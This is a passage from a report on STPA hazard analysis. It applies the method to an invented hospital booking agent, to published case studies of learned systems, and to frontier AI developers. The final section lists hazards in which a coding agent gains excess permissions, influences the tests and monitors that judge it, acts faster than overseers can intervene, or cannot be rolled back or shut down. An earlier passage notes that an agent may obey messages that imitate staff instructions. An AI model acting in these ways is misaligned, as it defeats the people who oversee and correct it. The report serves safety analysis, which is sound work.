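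Analysts can use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, a computer that operates an aircraft's wheel brakes is responsible for preventing skids, so it has to detect them, which requires a measurement of wheel speed. The hospital's booking staff are responsible for suspending the agent when it makes harmful changes, so they have to know which appointments it has deleted and whether patients still need them. But in the hospital's first design, they receive only a nightly message with the total number of changes.

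Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal such a gap. It may show that a controller lacks the information to choose a safe command, as in the hospital, or that someone receives information but can't act on it. For example, a night receptionist might see every deletion but have no permission to suspend the agent.

A person can influence a system without controlling it. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the pilot has no authority over them. Likewise, a patient's message may prompt the agent to book an appointment without making the patient its controller. This distinction is harder to maintain when the agent reads ordinary language, because it might obey a message that only looks like an instruction from staff. An analyst who has drawn patients' messages as information won't examine them as commands in step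 three. Leveson and Thomas expect such mistakes to matter little, because the analyst also examines faulty information in step four.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. There are four ways: the controller withholds the command, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The last applies only to commands that continue over time, such as braking.

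An unsafe control action has five parts. In "the agent deletes an appointment when the patient still needs it (wrong bookings)", the source is the agent, the type is a command given, the control action is to delete a record, the context is that the patient still needs the appointment, and the link is to the hazard of wrong bookings. The context is essential because designers would leave a command out of the system if it were always unsafe.

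These are the entries for two of the hospital's commands:

| Way of being unsafe | Suspend the agent (by staff) | Delete a record (by the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Staff do not suspend the agent while it is deleting appointments that patients still need (wrong bookings) | The agent does not delete an old address after the patient has moved (exposed records) |
| Given | Staff suspend the agent when nobody is free to take bookings by hand (booking outage) | The agent deletes an appointment when the patient still needs it (wrong bookings) |
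| Wrong time or order | Staff suspend the agent more than an hour after it starts deleting needed appointments (wrong bookings). Staff suspend it after it has deleted an old appointment but before it has booked the replacement (wrong bookings) | The agent deletes a record before the backup system has copied it (lost control) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable: the command is a single press of a button | The agent continues a bulk deletion after removing the last expired appointment (wrong bookings) |

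A suspension that lasts too long would appear under a separate command, "resume the agent". Leveson and Thomas treat an aircraft crew's command to switch off the brake computer in the same way. Their table lists it as unsafe for the crew to leave a malfunctioning computer on, or to switch off a working one when they need its skid protection. So a hospital can't make its agent safe just by telling staff to suspend it whenever they are in doubt.

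Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but an analyst can still overlook a context even if no fifth category exists. This is a particular problem for the agent, since nobody can list every message it might receive.

The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's beliefs about them. "The agent deletes an appointment when it wrongly believes the patient has cancelled" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, and causes belong in step four. The analyst keeps an unsafe action in the table even when a safeguard exists. The hospital may have good backups, but in STPA the analyst considers the worst case, in which they fail.

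Each entry then becomes a constraint on a controller, such as "the agent must not delete an appointment that the patient still needs". Engineers could write this as a rule in an ordinary program, but in a learned system they can train the agent to follow it and test the result without any guarantee that it will always comply. They can also enforce the constraint outside the agent, for instance with a separate program that holds each deletion until a staff member approves it.

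### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller might issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, or why a correct command might not be carried out properly.

A controller may act unsafely because it has broken down, because its decision rule is flawed, because it received an unsafe command from another controller, or because its process model is wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analyst has to find out why. Leveson and Thomas describe a brake computer that withholds braking because its process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped. This can happen when the measured wheel speed briefly falls to zero while the anti-skid system is working, even though the aircraft is still rolling.

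In one case at the invented hospital, staff do not suspend the agent while it is deleting needed appointments. At nine on a Saturday morning, a clinic writes that its Monday list is "closed", meaning full. The agent takes this to mean cancelled and deletes 40 appointments. The change count in that night's message is 290, close to the usual 300, so staff believe the agent is working normally and leave it running. No screen shows them which appointments were deleted. On Monday, a patient who received a cancellation notice misses cancer treatment.

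Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing a scenario like this with a list of single causes. "Ambiguous message", "weekend" and "no list of deletions" each look minor alone, but the loss came from their combination.

If the hospital doesn't want staff to approve every deletion, it has to give them better feedback. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, a tutorial by the handbook's co-author, provides templates for turning scenarios into requirements. One of them states that an operator must be notified of an event within a set number of seconds. The hospital's version could be:

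> When the agent deletes a future appointment and neither the patient nor the clinic has confirmed the deletion on a separate form, the duty clerk must receive a notice within five minutes that names the appointment.

The confirmation has to come through a separate form because the agent misread the message as a valid request to cancel, and a check that relied on that reading would have passed.

Engineers can test this requirement by making 200 unconfirmed deletions in a copy of the system, at random times including nights and weekends, and measuring how long each notice takes. The system would fail if any notice were late. Even if all 200 arrived in time, the true rate of late notices could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

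STPA shows where a time limit is needed, but engineers have to choose the limit themselves. Leveson and Thomas often write "TBD seconds" in their examples. If the hospital allowed five minutes for the notice and 15 for the clerk to read it and suspend the agent, 40 minutes of the hour would be left to restore the appointments. The Saturday scenario shows that the hospital would also need a separate requirement that a clerk be on duty whenever the agent is running.

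The right command can have no effect. For example, the clerk might suspend the agent after it has passed a bulk deletion to the database. The agent stops as designed, but the database goes on deleting. The hospital must therefore also require the database to halt, within, say, one minute of the suspension, any deletion the agent started.

### A stricter way to build scenarios

Berger finds that the handbook describes this fourth step "rather vaguely". Users have told Thomas that step three works well but step four "feels ad-hoc". In the original version of step four, analysts start from an unsafe control action and search backwards through a diagram of possible flaws. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) replaces this search with four broad scenarios, each in a fixed form, which analysts refine later.

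The table applies the forms for a withheld command to the staff who do not suspend the agent:

| Where the problem lies | Fixed form | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller receives correct information but does not give the command | A screen lists the wrong deletions, and staff leave the agent running |
| Feedback | The context is true, but the controller's information does not show it | The agent is deleting needed appointments, and nothing that staff receive shows this |
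| Path of the command | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | Staff press "suspend", and the signal never reaches the agent |
| Controlled process | The process receives the command but does not respond | The agent receives the signal and continues deleting |

Together the four forms cover the whole control loop. Similar forms exist for commands given, mistimed, or applied for the wrong duration. With four forms each, the hospital's eight unsafe control actions produce 32 broad scenarios, and a reviewer can easily check whether any is missing. Analysts still have to find the detailed causes within each scenario, and they may miss some.

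Thomas asks analysts to look for solutions to the broad scenarios, then refine the scenarios in more detail and look for solutions again. In an earlier set of slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas asks them to refine a broad scenario only if it has not already led to a solution.

To refine a scenario, analysts can assume that every component works correctly and ask what would have to happen for the scenario to occur. Thomas demonstrates this with a scenario in which the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors work as specified but report a landing while the craft is still in the air. A working sensor reports a landing when vibration exceeds a threshold, so the analyst asks the engineers what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. The legs unfolding or the parachute opening could do it. Thomas knew the cause of the crash when preparing this example, so it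 doesn't prove that analysts would have found the fault beforehand.

The same question shows the weakness of the hospital's nightly message. The total can be correct and look normal while needed appointments are disappearing, because wrong deletions can take the place of ordinary changes on any given day. An alarm for unusual totals would therefore not solve the problem, however carefully engineers chose the threshold.

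The method is harder to apply to an agent that has correct information and still acts unsafely. Thomas suggests asking system experts why the controller would make such a decision, and reports that this took less than 15 minutes in one real project. For a more rigorous analysis, the team examines the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal state and other inputs. But a trained model has no written decision rules, and its developers may not know why it deleted an appointment. In that case it helps to look for solutions before causes, because a program that holds deletions for approval works whatever the agent's reasons were.

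Thomas lists 14 evaluations of the new procedure in the nuclear, space, aviation, car and software industries. In every one, according to Thomas, it identified critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Some evaluations found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification but just before the aircraft entered service. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure has more rules, takes longer to teach, and may or may not take longer to carry out.

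These results are encouraging but hard to assess. Thomas developed the procedure and took part in several of the evaluations, and the slides leave blanks in the examples from real projects. The slides also don't compare the new procedure with repeating the old one, which might have found some of the same scenarios because people looked again.

### Does "uncontrollable" belong in the hazard list?

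One could object that the hospital's last two hazards are causes. Leveson and Thomas exclude causes from the hazard list because naming them too early narrows the search. An analyst who lists lost feedback as a hazard may concentrate on screens and alerts and overlook the scenario in which staff see the deletions and do nothing. The wording is also poor by their standards because both hazards name individual parts of the system, the staff and the agent, and "hazardous changes" has the same fault as "unsafe". The analyst could replace that phrase with "changes that lead to wrong bookings, exposed records or a booking outage".

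The two rows also do little to help rank risks. Leveson and Thomas rank results by the losses they lead to. Suppose the agent deletes an expired appointment from last year before the backup system has copied it. That action leads to lost control, and so to all four losses. Deleting a patient's next cancer appointment leads to wrong bookings, and so to only two. A ranking by number of losses would put the harmless deletion first. Berger adds a score, the Risk Priority Number, to identify the most critical results, which suggests that links to losses are not always enough.

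However, in the handbook's appendix of hazard lists from real projects in five fields, 19 of the 26 hazards lead to every loss on their list. Linking a hazard to every loss is therefore not a mistake, but it is also not unique to loss of control. On the aircraft list, "Loss of aircraft control" leads to both losses, and so do the six other hazards.

Many of these rows are full only because the lists are short and the losses tend to occur together. The aircraft list has two losses, harm to people and damage to property, and a crash causes both. Thomas's example of a hospital pain-relief pump has more varied losses, including death, unrelieved pain and leaked patient information, and none of its three hazards leads to all of them. A full row for lost control is therefore more informative in the pump example or the appointment example than in the aircraft list.

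The MIT handbook appears to treat lost control, but not lost feedback, as a hazard. Its example lists of hazards include "loss of aircraft control", "inability to control the aircraft" and "inability to decelerate after landing", but none includes a failure to notice something. An aviation case in *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) follows the same pattern. The hazard is loss of controlled flight, and the unsafe control action is that the pilot raises the nose at low airspeed. Inadequate cockpit feedback about the automatic throttle is one of the causes, because it contributes to the pilot's belief that the engines will provide more thrust.

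The aircraft examples only weakly support putting loss of control on the hospital's list. An uncontrolled aircraft will probably crash soon, whereas the appointment agent might run unsupervised for weeks and do no harm.

The alternative is to remove both rows and treat lost control and lost feedback as causes in step four. Lost feedback then appears among the problems with feedback, and lost control among the problems with the path of the command or the controlled process. This would change the invented example as follows:

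| | Listed as hazards | Treated as causes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | Five | Three |
| Marks in the hazard-loss table | 15 | Seven |
| Hazards that lead to missed care | Four | Two |
| The agent deletes an expired appointment before the backup | Leads to lost control | Leads to no hazard |
| The "suspend" signal fails | The analyst considers it from step one | The analyst finds it in step four, perhaps several times |
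| Time limits | One hour for every change | Separate limits for each scenario |

The shorter list makes ranking easier because it separates harmful deletions from harmless ones. But Leveson and Thomas say that an important unsafe action with no link to a hazard may mean a hazard is missing. An analyst who considers every deletion without a backup important would have a reason to put lost control back on the list.

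The shorter list also makes shared weaknesses easier to miss. Suppose one alert system warns staff of wrong bookings, exposed records and outages. Its failure would appear in three scenarios, and three teams might each add a safeguard that relies on that same system. If the table had a row for lost feedback, the analyst would see from the start that one failure affects every loss.

As a compromise, the analyst can write fallback constraints, which state what must happen once a hazard has occurred. For example, if a needed appointment disappears, staff must learn of it within five minutes and restore it within an hour. This brings detection and control into step one without adding hazards, and each hazard can have its own time limit. The analyst should also record which constraints depend on the same alert, clerk or command. This approach is probably best for the hospital because it keeps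 the ranking useful and still reveals shared weaknesses.

Under either classification, the number of exposed losses depends on what the safeguards share. A separate alarm for outages, for instance, would let staff respond to an outage even if the main alert system had failed.

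## Hazard analyses of learned systems in medicine, policing and engineering

Analysts who have applied STPA to real learned systems have mostly left lost control and lost feedback off their hazard lists. Their tables are still relevant to the argument because they show which other hazards can lead to every loss and, in one case, whether a failure to monitor the system can.

*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) contains two of the most detailed analyses, one of a risk score for patients who receive addictive drugs and one of facial recognition in police work. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the risk score. Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert analysed facial recognition, and four people worked on both analyses.

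Neither team had direct access to its system or the data behind it. For the score, they used operating manuals, pharmacy procedures, state laws and earlier research. For facial recognition, they used patents, company descriptions, government testimony and software documentation. Jatho and colleagues therefore call both systems "notional", meaning that they resemble systems in use but may differ in detail from any one product.

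They also changed one of STPA's four ways in which a command can be unsafe. They replaced the handbook's criterion, that a command lasts too long or too short a time, with one that it is too high or too low. This suits a risk score, which has a value but no duration.

### A risk score for prescriptions

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme meant to reduce addiction, misuse and overdoses. Most require doctors and pharmacists to check a patient's risk score before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a score from a learned model.

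The team began with more than thirty losses and merged them into five:

- death, injury or disability
- unequal benefits and harms
- social or economic injury
- worse healthcare
- patients pushed into crime or unsafe treatment

They then identified 11 hazards. They analysed two of the seven main control loops, one covering patient care and the other covering the developers' choices about the problem and the data, and found 13 unsafe control actions.

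Their main finding is that the score doesn't measure what the programmes are meant to achieve. The programmes' stated goals are to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but the developers optimised the score to reduce drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. That choice rests on the assumption that reducing diversion saves lives, and the analysis of the control loops suggests how it could instead increase deaths. A patient with a high score may lose their doctor, or a pharmacist may turn them away. Some of these patients then buy drugs illegally, with nobody to guard against an overdose. Doctors also have a reason to drop such patients, because the system scores a doctor's patients as a group and a high total may draw attention.

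Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This fits the team's account but doesn't show that the scores caused any deaths, because the illegal drug supply was also changing. Detection can nevertheless fail when all the instruments work, since an official who watched only diversion would have concluded that the programmes were succeeding.

Other researchers had already found this gap, after what Jatho and colleagues describe as substantial effort, whereas it emerged in the first steps of STPA. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier researchers, because a team that has read the literature can find a known problem quickly with almost any method.

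The score also makes many errors. Jatho and colleagues cite the economist A. E. Kilby, who built and tested models on similar data. Only 11 per cent of patients with the top 1 per cent of scores were true positives, and this group included only 37 per cent of the patients who needed the intervention. In a population of 100,000, these rates would put 1,000 patients in the top group, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 187 of the 297 who needed help. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing either kind of error.

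### Facial recognition in police work

By 2016, more than 3,200 state and local police agencies in the US had reported using facial recognition in investigations. In their analysis of such a system, Jatho and colleagues identify nine losses, 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Four of the losses affect society, such as the loss of justice, and five affect individuals, such as physical harm or the loss of a job after a wrongful arrest.

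In the researchers' diagram, both the police who use the software and the developers who build it control it, but the researchers analysed only the developers. They treated the development team as a controller and its work as three controlled processes: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and monitoring it after release. A decision during development can then be an unsafe control action. For example, if developers never define success in social and ethical terms, investigators may trust the software's matches too much. A witness may then wrongly confirm a match, and the police may obtain a warrant for someone who merely looks like the suspect.

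Small error rates matter here too when a system is used on many people. If police ran a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

One of the 32 unsafe control actions is a failure to monitor the system's social and ethical performance after release. The team calls it unsafe because a change in performance "will not be detected and corrected". They link it to six hazards: wrongful warrants, misplaced confidence in results, unauthorised use, false matches, missed matches, and unequal performance between demographic groups. They also judge that unauthorised use can lead to all nine losses, which implies that a failure to monitor can as well.

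This is the closest their work comes to the argument about detection, but unauthorised use can also result when developers don't define the problem clearly or release the software without validating their release criteria. The omission with the widest effect is failing to set a risk tolerance, which the team links to 15 of the 21 hazards. Without a risk tolerance, there is no threshold of harm that can trigger a response.

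In Leveson's terms, that is a missing goal. This one omission affects most of the hazard list, which is a counterexample to the idea that goals usually go wrong about one thing at a time.

The links between failures and hazards also depend on judgement. The team's table links failing to set alert thresholds to six hazards, but not to unauthorised use. The reason is unclear, since monitoring without an alert or a corrective action would not stop unauthorised use either.

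### The hazards that lead to every loss

In the table for the prescription score, only one hazard leads to all five losses: a leaked score. In the table for facial recognition, four hazards lead to all nine. Under STAMP's broad definition all five are failures of control. In the narrower sense of being able to notice a problem and correct it, they differ:

| Hazard | Is it a loss of control or detection? |
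|---|---|
| Leaked score | Neither. Someone can leak a score while staff remain able to monitor and correct the scoring |
| Investigator bias | Partly detection. An investigator who trusts the software too much does not notice a false match |
| Operator error or poor training | Neither in itself. The controls and displays may work, but the operator uses them badly |
| Unauthorised use | Control over the users is lost. The software may do exactly what they ask |
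| Database tampering | Control over the stored photographs is lost, and detection too if staff do not notice the changes |

Neither table lists a system that nobody can control as a hazard. The closest hazard, in the facial recognition table, combines missing guidance with "lax control" of the confidence level the software requires for a match, and leads to eight of the nine losses.

The tables therefore can't confirm the claim directly. Like the handbook's lists, they show that hazards other than lost control can also lead to every loss. About two thirds of the cells in each table are marked (35 of 55 for the score and 129 of 189 for facial recognition), so an average hazard already leads to most of the losses.

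Three of the five hazards in the table above have no cause in the analysis. None of the 13 unsafe control actions for the prescription score leads to a leak, and none of the 32 for facial recognition leads to investigator bias or operator error. These gaps result from the scope the teams chose. Bias and operator error arise mainly among the police, whose side of the diagram the teams did not analyse, and a leak probably arises in one of the five loops they set aside. But designers who derived requirements only from the unsafe control actions would have no requirement to prevent a leak, the one hazard that leads to every loss.

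*TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (Charnetzki, 2025), a later analysis of a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents, does list failures of both detection and correction. One entry is output of unacceptable quality that "goes undetected", and a separate entry is a user who is unable to correct it. Both concern the quality of the model's output, so they are narrower than an inability to notice or correct hazards of any kind.

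### A tool that reads managers' reports

*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes how the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that supports US space programmes, applied STPA to one of its own tools. The tool analyses weekly reports that managers write about their customers. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and a second compares them across customers. If two problems are at least 65 per cent similar, the tool passes them to a person as a possible risk to several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base.

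Because this tool is meant to detect risks, one of the four losses in its analysis is that the company fails to identify a valid risk. The hazards include a model that overlooks an important risk and managers who leave bad news out of their reports. Better models would not fix those omissions, because no model can find a problem that nobody wrote down. The remedy in the analysis is guidance and training for managers, with the number and source of negative reports as feedback.

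Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures and sorted the loss scenarios by cause:

| Kind of scenario | Number |
|---|---|
| Flawed decision rule, unsafe input from another controller, or failed controller | 39 |
| Flawed process model | 19 |
| Inadequate feedback | 25 |
| Command not carried out | 23 |
| Command carried out badly | 33 |
| Problem in the controlled process | 30 |

The first three rows concern scenarios that lead to an unsafe control action. Crombie and Byrne give a total of 69 such scenarios, but the rows add up to 83. Some scenarios may belong to two categories, or one of the figures may be wrong. Inadequate feedback accounts for roughly a third of the scenarios on either total.

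The last three rows add up to 86, as stated, and cover scenarios with no unsafe control action, in which the controller gives a suitable command but the hazard arises anyway. These are more than half of all the scenarios, whichever total is right for the others, so an analysis limited to unsafe control actions would have missed most of the list. However, the counts are weak evidence about risk. The 39 in the first row, for instance, come from writing three scenarios for each of the 13 control structures, regardless of how likely any of them was.

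The analysis produced over 100 mitigations. Many, such as peer review, staffing and access controls, would suit any software project. Those specific to AI include choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs. Crombie and Byrne assign one safeguard, active monitoring of inputs and results for drift, to several hazards. This is efficient, but if the monitoring fails, all of those hazards may go unnoticed. Their slides do not show which hazard leads to which loss, so readers cannot check whether such a failure would expose the system to all four losses.

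They also began analyzing a planned system that finds faint objects in infrared images of space. Monitors check the images going into its neural network and the results coming out, but the monitors need training or tuning too, so they share some of the network's weaknesses. The system delivers each processed image very soon after receiving it, which leaves people little time to intervene.

### Sepsis warnings, insulin doses and generated images

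In *From Silos to Systems* (2024, since revised), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three systems that use different kinds of learning. For each system, they drew three boundaries, for example around data collection, model development and use, and analysed each separately. They used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The first system is a linear model from a Dutch hospital that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. At the time of the analysis, it ran in the background and doctors did not act on its predictions. The analysis found 33 unsafe control actions. The system can fail to raise an alarm, raise a false or late one, or raise too many. Doctors who receive too many false alarms may ignore or disable them, and then miss the true ones.

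A subtler hazard comes from the training data. Hospital records contain signs of what doctors already suspected, such as the tests they ordered. A model that learns from these signs could look accurate in testing but warn only after a doctor is already suspicious, when the warning is of little use.

The second system, still at the research stage in Canada, is an insulin pump for people with diabetes. It is controlled by a reinforcement learning agent, a model trained by rewarding good results. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, the agent chooses the amount and timing of the insulin, and the pump delivers it, with no person in the loop. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions, all involving too much or too little insulin. If the sensor gives a wrong reading, the agent can choose a dangerous dose even when it acts exactly as trained. The patient might feel that something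 is wrong but has no direct way to tell the agent or the pump.

In the third case, a filmmaker uses an image generator to draw storyboards for a client. The generator includes filters that block unacceptable prompts and images. The analysis found 47 unsafe control actions, many of them failures of coordination between teams. For example, the team responsible for safety requirements may deliver them too late, so the product team launches with filters designed for another use. In one scenario, the product team receives no feedback from the filter that checks finished images, so it does not know what the filter blocks or allows. Filters can also be too strict, and one designed around English may block a disproportionate amount of material in other languages.

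Rismani and colleagues published hazard-loss tables for all three systems. With the two from Jatho and colleagues, they allow a comparison across five cases:

| System | Losses | Hazards | Hazards that lead to every loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription score | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Facial recognition | 9 | 21 | 4 |
| Sepsis warning | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Image generation | 6 | 9 | 0 |

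Every hazard in the insulin analysis leads to all four losses: injury, lower quality of life, lower efficiency and cost. One hazard is that the physician "cannot monitor the patient's status". This is a clear failure of detection, so the argument predicts that it will lead to every loss. But a dose that is slightly too small also leads to every loss, because almost any medical error can cause all four. The result is as uninformative as the aircraft hazards that the handbook links to every loss.

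The sepsis tables are a harder test of the claim that a system that cannot be monitored carries every identified loss, because they list three failures of detection as separate hazards. Developers may fail to adequately evaluate the model's performance, its interpretability, or its privacy and fairness. Poor evaluation of performance can lead to injury, damaged reputation and lower quality of care, but only poor evaluation of privacy and fairness leads to a loss of privacy. When an analyst divides detection by what people are looking for, each failure leads to only some of the losses, and all three must occur together to cover every loss.

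Even then, the row omits loss of time, because none of the three leads to it. This may be an oversight. In the same table, doctors lose time when a model performs badly, and a team that never checks performance could easily release such a model.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, combined STPA with a second method to analyse a prototype robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing and people misreading the robot's state, while its components worked. There are several ways to stop the robot, including a voice command, an on-screen control for the operator and a hardware emergency stop. The emergency stop is independent of the software, so it can still work if a fault disables the voice command.

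### Adapting the method to learned components

Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps of STPA worked for all three systems but needed changes in three areas. The first was opacity. Developers can see little of what a model has learned and have little control over it, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model would contain few things that anyone could change. The analysts therefore drew boundaries around the processes of building and using the model, where people make decisions.

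Autonomy made it harder to identify what controls what. The sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system becomes a controller because it constrains what they do. The analysts diagrammed both cases because the same software has different unsafe control actions in each. They also added a type of loss scenario in which a model gains capabilities through retraining, updates or wider use without matching improvements to its safeguards.

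People can use the image generator's complex output for almost anything, so a boundary around "use of the generator" would be too vague to show which hazards anyone could control. The analysts chose one use, a storyboard for a client's video, in which the filmmaker chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish. This made the analysis manageable but left out every other use. They also had to include losses of creativity and diversity, among others, on which stakeholders may disagree far more than they do about a crashed aircraft.

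These changes help analysts work around a model they can't inspect, but do not explain why it acts as it does. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the analysis done on paper with experiments. Its example is a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then test the trained model on each part while adding noise to the drone's sensors, delaying the motors by up to five time steps, or raising the wind to as much as 40 miles per hour. Conditions in which the drone fails become loss scenarios, which the developers use to change the rewards and retrain the model.

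One of the drone's safety constraints requires the system to detect when the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle and prevent a collision. An older drone might use separate modules for perception and steering, but this one uses a single learned policy to turn sensor readings into flight commands. A flaw in that policy could therefore disable both detection and response unless engineers add an independent safeguard. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests provide no formal guarantee, so a drone that copes with every disturbance they tested may still fail under another.

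### The limits of case studies

These cases show that analysts can apply STPA to learned systems and produce findings that designers can use. The effort can be modest. The lead analyst of the image generator spent 10 to 12 hours on each of its three parts. Testing the model alone would have missed some findings. For example, an audit of the sepsis model's accuracy would not reveal that doctors might misread its alarms.

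None of the analyses measures whether the method prevents accidents. To find out, researchers would have to compare losses between similar systems designed with and without STPA. The sepsis and insulin systems were not yet treating patients, and the two teams that studied the prescription score and facial recognition were outsiders. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of earlier studies, lists their outputs as safety requirements and sometimes new system designs, which can prevent accidents only if someone implements them and they work.

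A case study also cannot show that an analysis is complete. Jatho and colleagues note that the team's expertise limits what STPA finds more than it limits what conventional methods find. In the PHASE study, one author led all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. That check can reveal a known hazard that the analyst forgot, but not one that nobody has thought of. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an account of the image generator work, acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that the analysis was not a full STPA.

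Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, examine the same system and compare their lists. The comparison would also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose two teams work independently and each finds 20 hazards, ten of them shared. Each team found half of the other's hazards, which suggests that each found about half of all the hazards, or 20 out of 40. Together they found 30, so about ten remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.

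## Hazard analyses of frontier AI developers

AI developers use their own models as coding agents, which write software, run commands and change the company's internal systems. These companies have the same kind of control loops as the invented hospital. Engineers and a safety team give the agent commands, the agent changes the codebase (the company's shared store of program code), and monitors and reviewers report what it did. The agent is both a process that the engineers control and a controller of the code.

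The hospital's booking agent could not rewrite its supervisors' procedures. A coding agent may come closer to doing so, because the code it works on can include the software that trains, tests or monitors AI models.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues analysed a generic frontier AI developer. They had no access to a company's operational data, so they based the developer on safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and system cards (the documents that accompany a new model). Most of the company documents came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The team assumed that the developer already has substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of new code and restricted environments for at least some agents. They then asked whether serious risks remain with these safeguards in place.

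They say that a developer has lost control when people "can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes an AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit makes this definition close to the sense of controllability used here, but auditing is a form of detection, so their "loss of control" also includes failing to notice the changes. It is also unclear whether a company has lost control when it lacks any one of the four abilities or only when it lacks all of them. A company that could halt its agents but could not tell what they had changed would have lost control under the first reading but not the second.

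### Six losses and eight hazards

The six losses are ones the developer and its executives could suffer: proprietary information, the integrity of its ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or code. The list omits death and injury, which Carlucci and colleagues assign to society, a stakeholder one level above the developer. For society, a stolen model might mean that dangerous technology spreads beyond anyone's control. "Every identified loss" therefore covers much less here than it would in a list written by the public.

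An appendix links each hazard to its losses:

| Hazard (shortened) | Information | Policies | Reputation | Revenue | Legal standing | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Its output enters the codebase without effective independent checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Only automated filters decide what feedback people see | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
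| Safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The task goes beyond what the developer has validated | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| The AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI influences the tests, monitors or data used to judge it | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown | | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |

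The inability to roll back or shut down an AI is the clearest failure of control in the table, but it leads to only three losses, fewer than any other hazard. One of these, the loss of human control, follows almost by definition. At first sight, the low count contradicts the claim that an uncontrollable system exposes every loss.

That row describes only part of control, though. If a shutdown fails, the corresponding safety constraint requires staff to isolate the AI from the network or revoke its credentials, and either step could still prevent a leak. The row should probably still have more marks, because under STPA's worst-case rule, an AI that nobody can shut down could keep breaking a safety policy or a law until somebody found another way to stop it.

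The two hazards closest to a failure of detection, filtered feedback and oversight that is too slow, each lead to five of the six losses. Filtered feedback lacks a mark only for revenue and slow oversight only for policies, so together they cover all six. The missing mark for revenue is also doubtful, because a company that loses its proprietary information will usually lose shareholder value too. Carlucci and colleagues say other analysts could well produce different hazards and control structures from the same documents. Of the 48 cells, 37 are already marked, so a few changes of judgement would fill several more rows.

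The only full row concerns a false belief. If safeguards are weaker than the AI's capabilities require, the people who set them probably have a wrong process model of the AI. This is an exception to the idea that a controller's process model is usually wrong about one thing at a time, because the same mistake affects every safeguard designed for a weaker AI.

The safety constraints support the claim better than the table does. For each hazard, Carlucci and colleagues wrote one constraint to prevent it, one to fall back on if it occurs, and one to recover from losses. All eight fallback constraints depend on detecting the condition and then correcting it. For example, if the AI acts faster than its overseers can respond, the system must detect the gap and then slow the AI down or hold back its output. A developer that could detect none of these conditions would lose all eight fallbacks, and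 so its second line of defence against every loss on the list. However, the fallbacks are worded alike partly because of how analysts write such constraints, and they would need different detectors. A tool that spots excessive permissions would not notice that an AI had influenced its own tests.

### Gaps in the published structure

The first of the three methods is STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Cody Fleming developed at MIT for systems that exist only as a concept. Its input is a concept of operations, a document describing who will control what and with what information. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate.

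AI developers publish no such document, so the team wrote one by combining published frameworks, company reports and laws. In a first pass, they turned it into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a command, a controlled process and a feedback channel. If the sources did not specify one of these, the team recorded it as absent, except for practices so common in the industry that nobody would assume an unmentioned one was absent. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reports, and judged each requirement to be supported, violated or unknown.

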